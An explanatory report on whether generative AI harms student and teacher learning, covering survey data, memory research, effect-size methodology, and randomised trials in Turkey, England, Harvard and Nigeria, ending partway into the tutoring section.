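# Whether generative AI degrades learning in schools and universities, and how the effect can be measured

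## Learning, performance and how each is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images in response to typed requests. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known example, in November 2022, and students soon began using it for homework, essays and revision. Students can have it write essays they were expected to write themselves, or explain a theorem when no teacher is available. Researchers disagree about how this affects students' knowledge, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure it. Essay quality, exam marks and what students remember a year later are separate outcomes, and AI can improve one while worsening another.

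In this report, outsourcing means having AI produce the work that the teacher set for the student. Learning support means having AI explain, ask questions or give feedback while the student does the work. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or the Chinese system Doubao, answers whatever the user asks. An AI tutor is a chatbot set up to teach, for example by giving hints instead of answers.

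### How many students use AI

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time British undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. Of these, 94% used AI for assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. The most common use was asking for a concept to be explained (61%). A quarter had put AI-written text into their work after editing it, and 12% had put it in directly, up from 3% in the 2024 survey. Asked why they used AI, 47% chose better work, 45% chose saving time, and only 19% chose learning more with AI than without it.

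American surveys give lower figures, which vary with the respondents' age, the date and the wording. A Pew Research Center poll of 1,458 teenagers found that 54% used chatbots for schoolwork (Small, 2026, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'*); in 2023, only 13% had used ChatGPT for school. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), from the research institute RAND, found that the share of students from middle school to college using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December. The middle-school share rose from 30% to 46%, according to the trade news site K-12 Dive. The highest figure, 70% of teenagers, is also the most recent. It comes from Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), based on a poll of 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026 (Education Week, 2026).

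The broadest data come from PISA, the test of 15-year-olds that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs in dozens of countries. In the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results*, 46% of students in member countries used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. The share who never or almost never used AI for schoolwork was 14%, with almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Vietnam, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

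Surveys of this kind record what students are willing to say about themselves. According to The New York Times' *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), Pew did not ask teenagers whether a chatbot had written their essays, though nearly 60% said that others at their school often cheated with chatbots. Surveys also do not measure learning. Of the teenagers in the Common Sense Media poll who use AI, 63% said they get answers to their schoolwork from it and 66% said it helps them understand the work, so many report both. In the RAND survey, 67% of students thought that AI use harms critical thinking, but Heather Schwartz, who co-directs RAND's youth panel, told Education Week that this belief does not prove that it does.

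### Why effort matters for memory

Psychologists showed long before chatbots existed that students are poor judges of their own learning. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about the sun or sea otters and four consecutive periods to learn it. One group read the passage in all four periods. A second read it in three and, in the fourth, wrote down everything they could remember. A third read it in one period and spent the other three recalling it, with no feedback on what they had missed. Half of each group took a final recall test five minutes later and the other half a week later.

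| What students did | Times they read the passage | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in four periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

Students who only reread a passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who practised recalling it, but much less after a week. The students who only reread were also the most confident that they would remember the passage. Psychologists use the term "testing effect" for the finding that trying to recall something makes it easier to recall later, even if the attempt is incomplete.

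In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) review several decades of experiments. They define performance as the temporary fluctuations in behaviour or knowledge that can be measured during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that support long-term retention and transfer to new situations. They describe many cases in which the two move in opposite directions. In a 1968 experiment, people practised tracking a target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided their movements. The guided group did better in training and on the first tests, but six weeks later it did worse than the unguided group and no better than people who had only watched.

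A chatbot that supplies the next step of a proof looks much like that guiding hand. The analogy has limits, since these experiments used short passages, word lists and simple movements, and a good explanation may help a student more than a push on the arm. But the experiments do settle which measurements can count as evidence of learning. Aided performance, the quality of a student's work while AI is available, is performance in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense. An unaided test, taken without AI and usually under supervision, shows what students can do alone. A delayed test is an unaided test given days, weeks or months after the learning, and shows what has lasted.

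One hypothesis is that AI removes the practice that produces learning, because a student who asks for the answer never makes the attempt that would have fixed it in memory. A competing hypothesis is that AI helps students learn, because most have no tutor of their own and a chatbot can give each of them explanations, questions and corrections at any hour. According to Digital Watch's *OECD says generative AI reshapes education with mixed results*, the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* warns against replacing productive struggle but also describes early trials in which AI tutoring tools improved results, particularly in mathematics.

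Both hypotheses predict better homework, so homework quality cannot show which is right. Their predictions differ for tests taken without AI, and differ more clearly when those tests are delayed. Few studies have used such tests. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* (Barnard, Fesler and Loeb) cites a review that identified more than 800 relevant papers but only 20 high-quality causal studies, most of them on short-term task performance.

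### Effect sizes

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers compare results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The effect size is the gap between two group averages in that unit:

effect size = (average of the AI group − average of the comparison group) ÷ SD

Suppose an exam has an average of 60 marks and an SD of 15, and students with an AI tutor average 66. The gain is 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4 SD, or 10% of the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.4 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 66th percentile. If the SD were 10 instead, the same six marks would be a gain of 0.6 SD, but still 10% of the average.

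News reports tend to give effects as percentages. *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning*, by Atagün, reports that Turkish high-school students who had practised mathematics with a chatbot scored up to 17% worse than their peers once they lost access to it. Without the SD, that figure can't be compared with a trial result of 0.2 SD. Roediger and Karpicke give enough detail to do the conversion. After a week, their students who had mostly practised recall remembered 61% of the passage, while those who had only reread it remembered 40%. The gap is 21 percentage points, a relative difference of about 50%, or 1.26 SD.

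The choice of test also affects the measured effect size. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds and reviews research on teaching, warns in its review of mathematics teaching that tests written by a study's own researchers tend to inflate effect sizes. For mastery learning, in which pupils must do well on one unit before starting the next, it reports an effect of 0.70 SD from a synthesis of 36 older studies, but 0.07 SD from two later studies of an English programme, with 10,114 pupils in 127 schools. The programmes also differed, so the choice of test explains at most part of the gap. An effect of 0.7 SD from a small study with a researcher-written test is weak evidence that a similar effect would occur across a school system.

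### Trials and what goes wrong in them

An effect size is also only as reliable as the comparison behind it. Students who choose to use AI may already differ from those who do not, a problem called selection. Struggling students may turn to a chatbot out of need and keen ones out of curiosity, so a simple comparison of users with non-users could make AI look more harmful or more helpful than it is. In OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, a chapter of the PISA report, frequent AI users who had learned at school to assess AI's output scored slightly higher in science than students who used AI rarely or never. Advantaged students reported such lessons more often. The lessons may have helped, or the students who received them may have been ahead already.

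A randomised trial avoids selection bias by assigning people, classes or schools to conditions by chance, so that the groups start out alike on average. Without randomisation, researchers can instead use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which students to offer a tool, but the students decide whether to use it. Dropping those who ignored the tool reintroduces selection bias, because the students who kept using it were probably more diligent. Researchers therefore usually report the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being offered the tool, whether or not students used it. If half of the students take up an AI tutor and it raises their scores by 0.4 SD, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.2 SD. This is more useful than the effect on users alone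 to a headteacher deciding whether to buy the tutor, since some pupils at that school will ignore it too.

Contamination, where the "no AI" group uses AI anyway, is harder to deal with. Suppose 60% of the students given access to a chatbot use it, 40% of the control group use one on their own phones, and using one lowers exam scores by 0.4 SD. The two groups then differ by only (0.60 − 0.40) × 0.4 = 0.08 SD. Detecting an effect a fifth as large takes about 25 times as many students, so a trial of ordinary size would probably miss it. Dividing 0.08 by the 20-point gap in use recovers the 0.4, provided that offering access changes scores only through use and that both groups use chatbots in the same way.

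Blocking AI tools at school does not ensure that a control group goes without them. In the Common Sense Media poll, 44% of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had run into an AI tool that their school had blocked, and 59% of those had switched to a personal device. Researchers can keep AI away from a control group during an hour-long supervised session, but doing so for a whole term of homework is much harder. A null result from a term-long homework trial may therefore mean only that both groups used AI.

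Spillover is the effect of some students' AI use on classmates who do not use it. Users may pass on a chatbot's explanations or mistakes, and a teacher who sees flawless homework may speed up lessons for everyone. Spillover can hide a real effect because the results of both groups change together. Researchers reduce the problem by randomising whole classes or schools, but this makes estimates less precise. Pupils in the same school resemble each other, so randomising 20 schools with 1,000 pupils in total provides much less information than randomising 1,000 pupils individually.

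### Which outcome should count

Even a well-designed trial needs an outcome measure, and people disagree about which one to use. Some argue that closed-book tests measure skills that AI tools have made obsolete, because graduates will have those tools at work. This premise is hard to dismiss. The Star reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in August 2026 that it must redesign its teaching and assessment because AI can now complete most undergraduate tasks.

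One argument for learning to do a task without AI is that people who cannot do the task cannot check a tool that does it for them. The OECD says students need to be able to work both with and without such tools. In PISA 2025, almost two-thirds of students in member countries reached the relevant level in computational problem solving, a test of solving problems with digital tools, but only half did so and also showed basic proficiency in science, reading and mathematics (OECD, 2026). Stephenson and Armstrong recommend that universities set some assessments without AI and others that expect students to use it.

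Researchers tested both arguments on pocket calculators decades ago, and the results are fairly reassuring about lost skills. The Education Endowment Foundation relies on two meta-analyses (statistical syntheses of many studies), one by Hembree and Dessart in 1986 covering 79 studies and one by Ellington in 2003 covering 54. On tests that allowed calculators, pupils who had learned with them did better at computation than other pupils, by 0.64 standard deviations (SD) in the earlier synthesis and 0.41 in the later one. On tests without calculators, the differences were 0.14 and −0.02 SD, so their own arithmetic was about as good as other pupils'. Most of the apparent gain therefore depended on having a calculator during the test.

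The exceptions are younger children and heavy use. Hembree and Dessart found a loss of 0.15 SD at Grade 4 (age nine or ten) in tests without calculators. An English study found lower attainment among pupils who had access to calculators on most days and among those who rarely had it, though this was an association and may reflect selection. Teaching also mattered. Pupils in an English project that taught mental methods alongside calculators throughout primary school ended up more fluent in arithmetic than a comparison group and used calculators less often. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* therefore recommends regular but not daily use in primary school, and still expects pupils to know their number facts.

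Most of the studies in the 2003 synthesis tested pupils immediately after teaching, which leaves an important gap for the question of AI. The dissertation on which the synthesis built, *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000), had so little data on retention that the results were not statistically significant, and too little to analyse transfer at all. Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders fell behind on delayed tests, and the calculator studies do not rule out a similar loss.

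LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested the claim about checking more directly in *When calculators lie*. They gave American undergraduates an on-screen calculator programmed to give wrong answers on certain problems. For 1,994 minus 1,942, it displayed 60 instead of 52. Only 20 of the 94 students who used the calculator on that problem overrode the answer or re-entered the sum, and on a harder division only 8 of 109 did. Students with better numeracy were more likely to notice, and this held in two further studies with larger errors. Paying students for good performance raised overall accuracy but did not make them more suspicious. So the reply to the obsolescence argument is right that skill helps people catch a tool's mistakes. But skill alone is not enough, because most students who could easily have done the subtraction by hand never checked it.

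Chatbots can also take over more of the work than calculators can. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to divide by what, whereas a chatbot will choose the method, carry it out and write the explanation. Most of the favourable calculator results come from tools that left the reasoning to the pupil, so they may not apply to tools that do the reasoning as well. Most also date from when researchers could still find classrooms without calculators. LaCour and colleagues note that calculators are now so widespread that a controlled experiment on whether they caused a decline in mathematical ability is prohibitive or impossible. The share of British undergraduates who do not use AI for assessed work has already fallen to about one in seventeen.

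## Two Turkish experiments: students with a chatbot, and teachers with one

A supervised classroom is one of the few places where researchers can still keep AI away from a control group. In autumn 2023, a team led from the University of Pennsylvania used such classrooms at a large Turkish high school to measure how practising mathematics with a chatbot affects exam marks. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) reported that students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot then did worse than their peers. Their study is the source of the 17% loss in Atagün's article. Alp Sungu, a member of the team, later ran a trial in which Turkish teachers, not students, received the AI. Pupils' exam results did not fall on average, but their motivation fell, and the pupils of weaker teachers did worse.

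### Practising mathematics with GPT-4

Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11, from about fifty classes, took part in four 90-minute sessions that together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved an example or two on the board. Students then worked alone on four or five practice problems. Finally, they took a closed-book exam, without laptops, on problems that closely resembled the practice ones.

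In one grade 10 session, for example, students had a practice problem in which they counted the ways 12 people can form three teams of four. In the matching exam problem, they counted the ways 15 people can form three teams of five called A, B and C. The method is the same, except that the practice problem requires dividing by six, because the same three unnamed teams can appear in six different orders, and the exam problem doesn't, because its teams have names. A student who had only copied out the practice solution would probably miss this.

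The groups differed only in the practice period. Control classes used their textbook and course notes and had no devices. In the other classes, each student had a laptop that opened on one of two chatbots, GPT Base or GPT Tutor. Both ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

The school assigns students to its ordinary classes at random. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the 2024 working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports that the researchers then assigned whole classes to the three conditions, using a program that balanced the groups while allowing for timetables and a stock of 52 laptops. Each class stayed in the same condition for all four sessions. The main analysis covers 839 students and leaves out the honours classes, which the school does not fill at random. Graders from outside the school marked the papers, and both the practice and exam marks counted towards students'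 grades.

There was almost no contamination, a common weakness of AI trials, because a teacher and a member of staff watched each class to make sure that nobody opened another website. The chatbot was unavailable in five class sessions, for instance because the laptops arrived late. The researchers still counted those classes as having had it, so the results are intent-to-treat effects. Excluding those sessions made almost no difference to the results.

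### How the researchers set up the tutor

The two chatbots looked identical to students and differed only in their prompts, or hidden instructions. GPT Base's prompt contained the practice problem and directions to tutor the student through it and follow the student's instructions carefully. As a result, students who asked GPT Base for an answer usually got one.

GPT Tutor's prompt was much longer. The researchers told the chatbot to find out what the student had already done and where they were stuck before offering any help, to reveal as little as possible at first, and never to give the full solution. It could tell a student whether an answer was right. If a student gave the right answer without guidance, the chatbot had to ask for an explanation.

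For each practice problem, teachers wrote out the correct solution, the mistakes students often make and how to respond to them. Özge Kabakcı, a co-author and former head of the school's mathematics department, led this work. One grade 11 problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The prompt gave the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps leading to it, so GPT Tutor did not have to solve the problem itself. It also included a mistake some students would make, reading the slope as 2 instead of 2/3, and a suggestion to open with a question about the slopes of parallel lines.

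### Practice marks rose and exam marks did not

The table shows marks out of 100. Each chatbot group's figure is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of its chatbot.

| Group | Practice mark | Change from control | Exam mark | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | – | 32.1 | – |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | +48% | 26.7 | −17% (−0.19 SD) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | +127% | 31.7 | −1% (−0.01 SD) |

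Students did much better with either chatbot while they had it. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 5.4 marks lower than the control group. The standard deviation (SD) of the control group's marks was 27.7, so the loss was 0.19 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. The loss looks larger as a percentage, about 17%, because the problems were hard, some of them taken from university entrance exams, and the control group averaged only 32 marks. If the average had been 70, the same 5.4 marks would have been a loss of 8%.

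The size of the loss also depends on the statistical method. The 17% comes from a model that adjusts for each student's grades in the previous year and for the teacher, grader, session and grade level. Before the experiment, Bastani and colleagues registered a simpler analysis comparing the groups' average marks, which gives a loss of 3.5 marks, or 11%. Their other checks give losses between 4.1 and 6.9 marks. These results are all unlikely to be due to chance, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but a range of roughly 10% to 20% summarizes its size better than 17% alone.

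The estimated effect of GPT Tutor is close to zero and fairly precise, with a margin of error from a loss of about 0.11 SD to a gain of about 0.08 SD. The experiment could therefore have detected gains as large as those other researchers reported from supervised AI tutoring at Harvard and in Nigeria, but it found none that large.

The chatbots also narrowed the gap between strong and weak students during practice, as AI tools have done in studies of office work, but on the exam the gap was as wide as in the control classes. A teacher who judged students by their practice marks would have thought the weaker ones were catching up.

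### What students asked for

The researchers kept every message that students sent. Depending on the session, between 49% and 68% of students' opening messages to GPT Base either asked for the answer or repeated the question. Students knew from the first session that an exam without the chatbot would follow, but they were still opening this way in the fourth. By then, students using GPT Tutor most often opened with an attempted answer (24%), followed by a stock request for help (22%). Students averaged 15.5 minutes per session with GPT Base and about two minutes more with GPT Tutor.

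Bastani and colleagues treat attempted answers as a sign of real engagement. But some of these messages were as short as "is f(0) = 6", and GPT Tutor would confirm a correct answer. Some students may have guessed until it did, which would help to explain why the GPT Tutor group scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice but no higher on the exam.

Students who copied from GPT Base often copied mistakes. The researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", the most common request, ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time, used a wrong method 42% of the time and made arithmetic errors 8% of the time. Students may therefore have done worse on the exam because GPT Base's errors taught them wrong methods, or because they copied its answers without learning any method.

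To separate the two, the researchers matched each exam problem with its practice counterpart. If GPT Base's wrong methods had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems whose counterparts it tended to solve with a wrong method. The researchers detected no such effect. During practice, GPT Base's arithmetic slips lowered students' marks about as much as its wrong methods did, although high-school students who were following the working should have caught many of the slips. Bastani and colleagues conclude that most students were copying.

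Their figures also explain most of the gap between the two chatbots during practice. On problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, its estimated practice gain is about 36 marks, roughly the same as GPT Tutor's. GPT Tutor's 127% gain therefore mostly reflects the correct solutions that teachers had written into its prompt, and is not evidence of better teaching.

Students did not notice the harm. In a questionnaire after each exam, the GPT Base group rated their learning and their exam performance about as highly as the control group did. The GPT Tutor group thought they had done better than the control group, though they had done the same. Both chatbot groups were also willing to give up more exam time than the control group in return for AI help, about two minutes more for GPT Base and almost four more for GPT Tutor. Roediger and Karpicke's rereaders were similarly overconfident. Polls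 in which students say that AI helps them understand their work, such as the Common Sense Media one, are therefore weak evidence that it does.

### How far the student experiment reaches

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* is better evidence that unrestricted chatbots harm learning than that guardrails fix the problem, though it is often summarised as showing both. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had the correct solutions. The error analysis suggests that withholding answers mattered more, but no group had a chatbot with only one of the two changes. Students who used GPT Tutor did only as well on the exam as classmates who had practised with a textbook, so a school would not have improved its exam marks by paying for GPT Tutor and for teachers' time to write solutions to every problem.

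Hints may not be enough to improve on a textbook. Sungu told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, that the team had tested one tool with fairly simple prompts. In a later classroom experiment, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave every student an AI tutor. One group worked through problems from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the next problem for each student in the other group. The group with personalised problems scored 0.15 SD higher on the exam, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How personalized AI tutors can help students learn*. Because both groups had the tutor, the result is evidence for choosing problems well but does not show that the tutor beats a textbook.

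Students took the exam without assistance, but in the same session as the practice, so it didn't test how much they would remember later. Roediger and Karpicke found that a ranking can reverse within a week. The GPT Base group was already behind at the end of the lesson and probably would not have caught up without further study, though later lessons and homework may have made up the loss. GPT Tutor users had solved more practice problems, which might have helped them later, but the chatbot had led them step by step, much as the guiding hand led the joystick learners. The short gap did prevent students from turning to another chatbot between practice and exam. Evidence on lasting effects has to come from longer records, such as those that showed exam losses in a Chinese county.

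Practice marks counted towards students' grades, which probably encouraged students to copy answers even when they knew that copying would not help them on the exam. Much ordinary homework also counts towards grades, which makes the experiment realistic, but students might copy less from a chatbot when practice is not graded.

GPT-4 is also an old model by now. Current chatbots would get nearly all of these problems right, so copying from one would raise practice marks by much more than 48%. The working paper's results for practice problems on which GPT Base made no errors give a rough idea of how a more accurate chatbot would have affected the exam. The estimated exam loss for those problems is 3.5 marks, about two-thirds of the overall 5.4, but this estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero. Errors may therefore account for part of the harm, but copying a correct solution probably does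 some harm too, and students have less reason to check the work of a reliable chatbot.

Students in the experiment could not switch from GPT Tutor to a chatbot that gives answers, but students at home can do so in seconds. Many teenagers already get around their schools' blocks on AI tools. Many of the students who would gain most from GPT Tutor's restrictions might avoid them.

The school was not typical either. Of the 839 students in the main sample, 77% had two parents with college degrees and 62% had a private tutor. Harm from GPT Base did not vary clearly with previous grades, private tutoring or hours of study, but the experiment had few disadvantaged students. It also tested only mathematics, and the effect may differ in writing, which has no single right answer to copy.

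### Teachers with an AI assistant

When teachers use AI to prepare lessons, it can affect students who never use it themselves. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth report a randomised trial of this in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft released in June 2026. The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025, with 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in 14 middle and high schools belonging to a private chain in Turkey.

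Teachers in the AI group received an assistant built on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and adapted to Turkey's national curriculum. Some also received weekly reminders with statistics on their own use, according to the educational psychologist Paul Kirschner in *Efficient ≠ Good*. About two-thirds of the teachers' conversations with the assistant were requests for finished materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. Only a small share concerned teaching itself, such as how to deal with a misconception. Half of the conversations contained at most two messages from the teacher, so most teachers seem to have outsourced the work and used the results with little revision, much like the students who asked GPT Base for answers.

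Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the subject for its own sake, was 0.11 SD lower than in the control group. The fall was larger among pupils of teachers who had used AI heavily before the trial. Their confidence also fell, though the average effect is less certain.

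Average achievement did not change. The researchers measured it with standardised exams from outside the schools, so differences in teachers' marking cannot explain the results. Among pupils of lower-performing teachers, however, achievement fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD. Pupils of stronger teachers showed no reliable loss and may have gained slightly. In FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, Sungu suggested this may be because strong teachers treat AI output as a first draft, while weaker ones use it unchanged. Kirschner draws the harsher conclusion that a technology promoted as a way to even out the quality of teaching had widened the differences.

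That conclusion depends on whether the "lower-performing teachers" actually taught less well. The researchers identified them by their pupils' marks before the trial, and low marks may reflect the pupils as much as the teacher. AI-made materials might instead have harmed weaker pupils whoever taught them, perhaps because such pupils depend more on explanations pitched at their level. It is hard to tell from the trial which explanation is right, and training weak teachers would not help much if the problem lay in the materials.

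Many pupils also scored close to full marks on the exams. A pupil near the top has little room to show a gain, and might be able to learn somewhat less without losing marks. So the exams may have missed some harm to stronger teachers' pupils, even though none was measured.

Teachers in the control group could use any other AI tool, so the trial compares a custom assistant with whatever teachers were already doing. Sungu told FutureEd that the study may therefore understate the risks of relying heavily on AI materials. That would be true if general-purpose chatbots do similar harm, but the trial cannot confirm that they do because it has no group without AI. Teachers in the two groups may also have shared materials, which would further shrink the measured difference.

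The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so the cause of the fall in motivation is unknown. Sungu suspects that teachers who use AI-generated materials lose their personal voice and that lessons become uniform and dull. Other possible explanations include teachers spending less time thinking about each lesson or knowing the materials less well.

Sungu and colleagues call this a principal-agent problem, economists' term for when one person acts on behalf of another but has different interests. The teacher saves effort and the pupil is worse off. Teachers do not reliably notice the harm. On average, those in the trial did not change their views on whether AI helps pupils learn, but those who had used it more beforehand became more pessimistic and those who had used it less became more optimistic.

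If AI changes the lessons, it affects pupils whether or not they use chatbots themselves, so a study of students' own use of AI will miss this effect if it compares users with non-users in the same class.

### Time saved in English trials

The most favourable evidence on teachers comes from England, where researchers asked a different question. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) funded two ten-week randomised trials of AI lesson planning, both run by the National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER). In the first, described in EEF's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, science teachers of 11- to 13-year-olds planned lessons with ChatGPT and a short online guide. In the second, primary teachers used Aila, a free planning assistant from the curriculum publisher Oak National Academy.

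| Trial | Teachers | Comparison group | What the researchers measured | Result for the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, custom assistant, spring 2025 | 193 in 14 schools | Free to use other AI | Pupils' motivation, confidence and exam scores | Motivation 0.11 SD lower; average exam scores unchanged |
| England, ChatGPT, summer 2024 | 259 in 68 schools | Asked to use no generative AI | Planning time and quality of materials | 56 minutes a week instead of 82; no difference in quality |
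| England, Aila, autumn 2025 | 464 in 108 schools | Free to use other AI, but not Aila | Planning time and quality of materials | About 2.5 hours a week instead of 3.3; quality no worse |

Teachers saved 31% of their planning time with ChatGPT and 24% with Aila. In the ChatGPT trial, an expert panel judged the materials without knowing which teachers had used AI. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that AI cuts planning time without reducing lesson quality. Their review covers research available by October 2025, eight months before the Turkish draft came out.

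EEF's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that teachers in the Aila group used it for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week, and that use declined over the trial. If every lesson took equally long to plan, Aila could have saved at most 7% of their planning time, even if it planned those lessons instantly. The reported 24% saving is possible if the lessons planned with Aila were the most time-consuming ones, which is plausible because teachers mainly need it when they plan from scratch. But teachers recorded their own hours in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, so part of the saving may come from biased reporting. Teachers who used Aila more also saved more time, according to the same page. That fits a real effect, but teachers chose how much to use it, so selection could produce the same pattern.

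Time saved in planning may also not shorten the working week. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, reports a survey in which half the teachers said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had cut their hours. One in ten said it had added to their workload.

The English and Turkish results do not contradict each other, because neither English trial measured what pupils learned. A panel that reads worksheets can check whether they are accurate and well organised, but not whether pupils will find the lesson dull or whether the teacher understands the material well enough to answer questions about it. Sungu guesses that AI materials may be technically good enough but lack the teacher's style, and such materials would pass a panel review.

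Less planning time may even be part of the problem. Kirschner argues that teachers come to understand the content and their pupils by choosing examples and anticipating mistakes, so a tool that does this work removes some of the teaching. The EEF raises a milder version of this concern, advising schools to consider how much of the planning a tool takes over and how that affects teachers' expertise. In the Aila trial, the teachers who benefited most were new to the profession or less confident in their subject. If the weaker teachers in Turkey were similar, pupils may lose the most when their teachers save the most time. This is conjecture, because new teachers are not necessarily ineffective and no trial has measured both planning time and pupils' exam scores.

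The next English trial will not settle the matter either, because it is again planned to compare planning time and the quality of materials. EEF's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend on lesson planning* describes a study of colleges for 16- to 19-year-olds, due to start in February 2027, in which some departments will receive guidance on using Microsoft's AI assistant. Researchers will also observe some lessons and may hold focus groups with students. EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* also announces a £2.5 million fund for research on how generative AI affects learning itself, including what happens when people hand their thinking over to it.

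## Trials of supervised AI tutoring: Harvard, Nigeria and Sierra Leone

The Turkish students who practised with GPT Tutor did no better in the exam than classmates who used a textbook. Other AI tutoring had more success in randomised trials at Harvard, in Nigeria and in Sierra Leone, which are the strongest evidence that AI can raise learning. In each trial, adults chose the tool and the material and set aside time for students to use them. The comparison groups varied much more, from a well-taught class at Harvard to no extra teaching in Nigeria, and a gain over no teaching is much less impressive than the same gain over good teaching. In a fourth trial, in Tennessee, the comparison group used the same software without its AI tutor, and the researchers found no clear overall gain.

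| Trial | Students | AI tutoring | Comparison group | Test | Gain with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Undergraduates in one physics course | One lesson at home | Active-learning class on the same material | Straight after the lesson | 4.4 points against 3.6 |
| Nigeria | First year of senior secondary school | 12 after-school sessions in six weeks | No after-school sessions | After the programme | 0.31 SD; English alone 0.23 SD |
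| Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | About 15 hours, mostly in place of ordinary maths lessons | Ordinary maths lessons | Within days of the last lesson | 0.258 SD |
| Tennessee | 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 | One class period | Same software without AI | One week later | No clear overall gain |

### Harvard: a tutor at home against a class

Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues ran their trial in an introductory physics course and published it as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Instead of giving conventional lectures, Kestin has students work on problems together while he gives feedback, and explanations come after they have struggled a little. This method, called active learning, generally produces better results in physics than lecturing. In the University of Virginia's *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics*,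 a teaching specialist who has long promoted active learning admits to being somewhat alarmed by the result, but is glad that the researchers compared AI tutoring with such a strong method.

The experiment covered a lesson on surface tension and, a week later, one on fluid flow. For the first lesson, one group worked at home with the AI tutor while the other attended class, and the groups swapped for the second. Students took a test before and after each lesson. Because every student learned in both ways, a difference in ability between the groups cannot explain the average result.

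The tutor was a chatbot called PS2 Pal. Students using it worked through the same activities as the class, according to the Californian public broadcaster KQED, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for his own teaching. It was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Nobody supervised the students at home, but Kestin had already decided what they would study and in what form.

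Students averaged 4.4 points on the final test after using the AI tutor and 3.6 after the class, according to Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024). Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, describe this as roughly double the learning gain. That implies students averaged about 2.8 points before the lesson, then gained 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class. The average final score was only 22% higher with the tutor.

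This is a large effect against a strong comparison, but it comes from two lessons at a very selective university, and the students took the test immediately. In Roediger and Karpicke's study, students who reread the material were ahead after five minutes but behind a week later. Besides being taught by AI, the students at home could go at their own pace and repeat a step without holding anyone up. A workbook with the same activities and feedback notes might have produced part of the gain, but no group had one.

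Kestin told KQED that he does not intend the tutor to replace professors. The Virginia specialist thinks the result supports using AI in a flipped classroom, where students study new material before class and spend class time applying it.

### Nigeria: extra sessions and a mixed test

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an after-school programme in public secondary schools in Edo State. Over six weeks, first-year senior secondary students could attend 12 sessions to practise English grammar, vocabulary and writing with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Teachers were present throughout. According to a World Bank blog post by the researchers, they chose at random which students to invite, and the others had only their normal school day.

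The headline gain of 0.31 SD comes from a test that also covered knowledge of AI and digital skills, where students who had spent 12 sessions using a chatbot on a computer had an obvious advantage. The gain in English, which *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* names as the main outcome of interest, was 0.23 SD, about a quarter smaller. This is the better figure to compare with results from other tutoring programmes.

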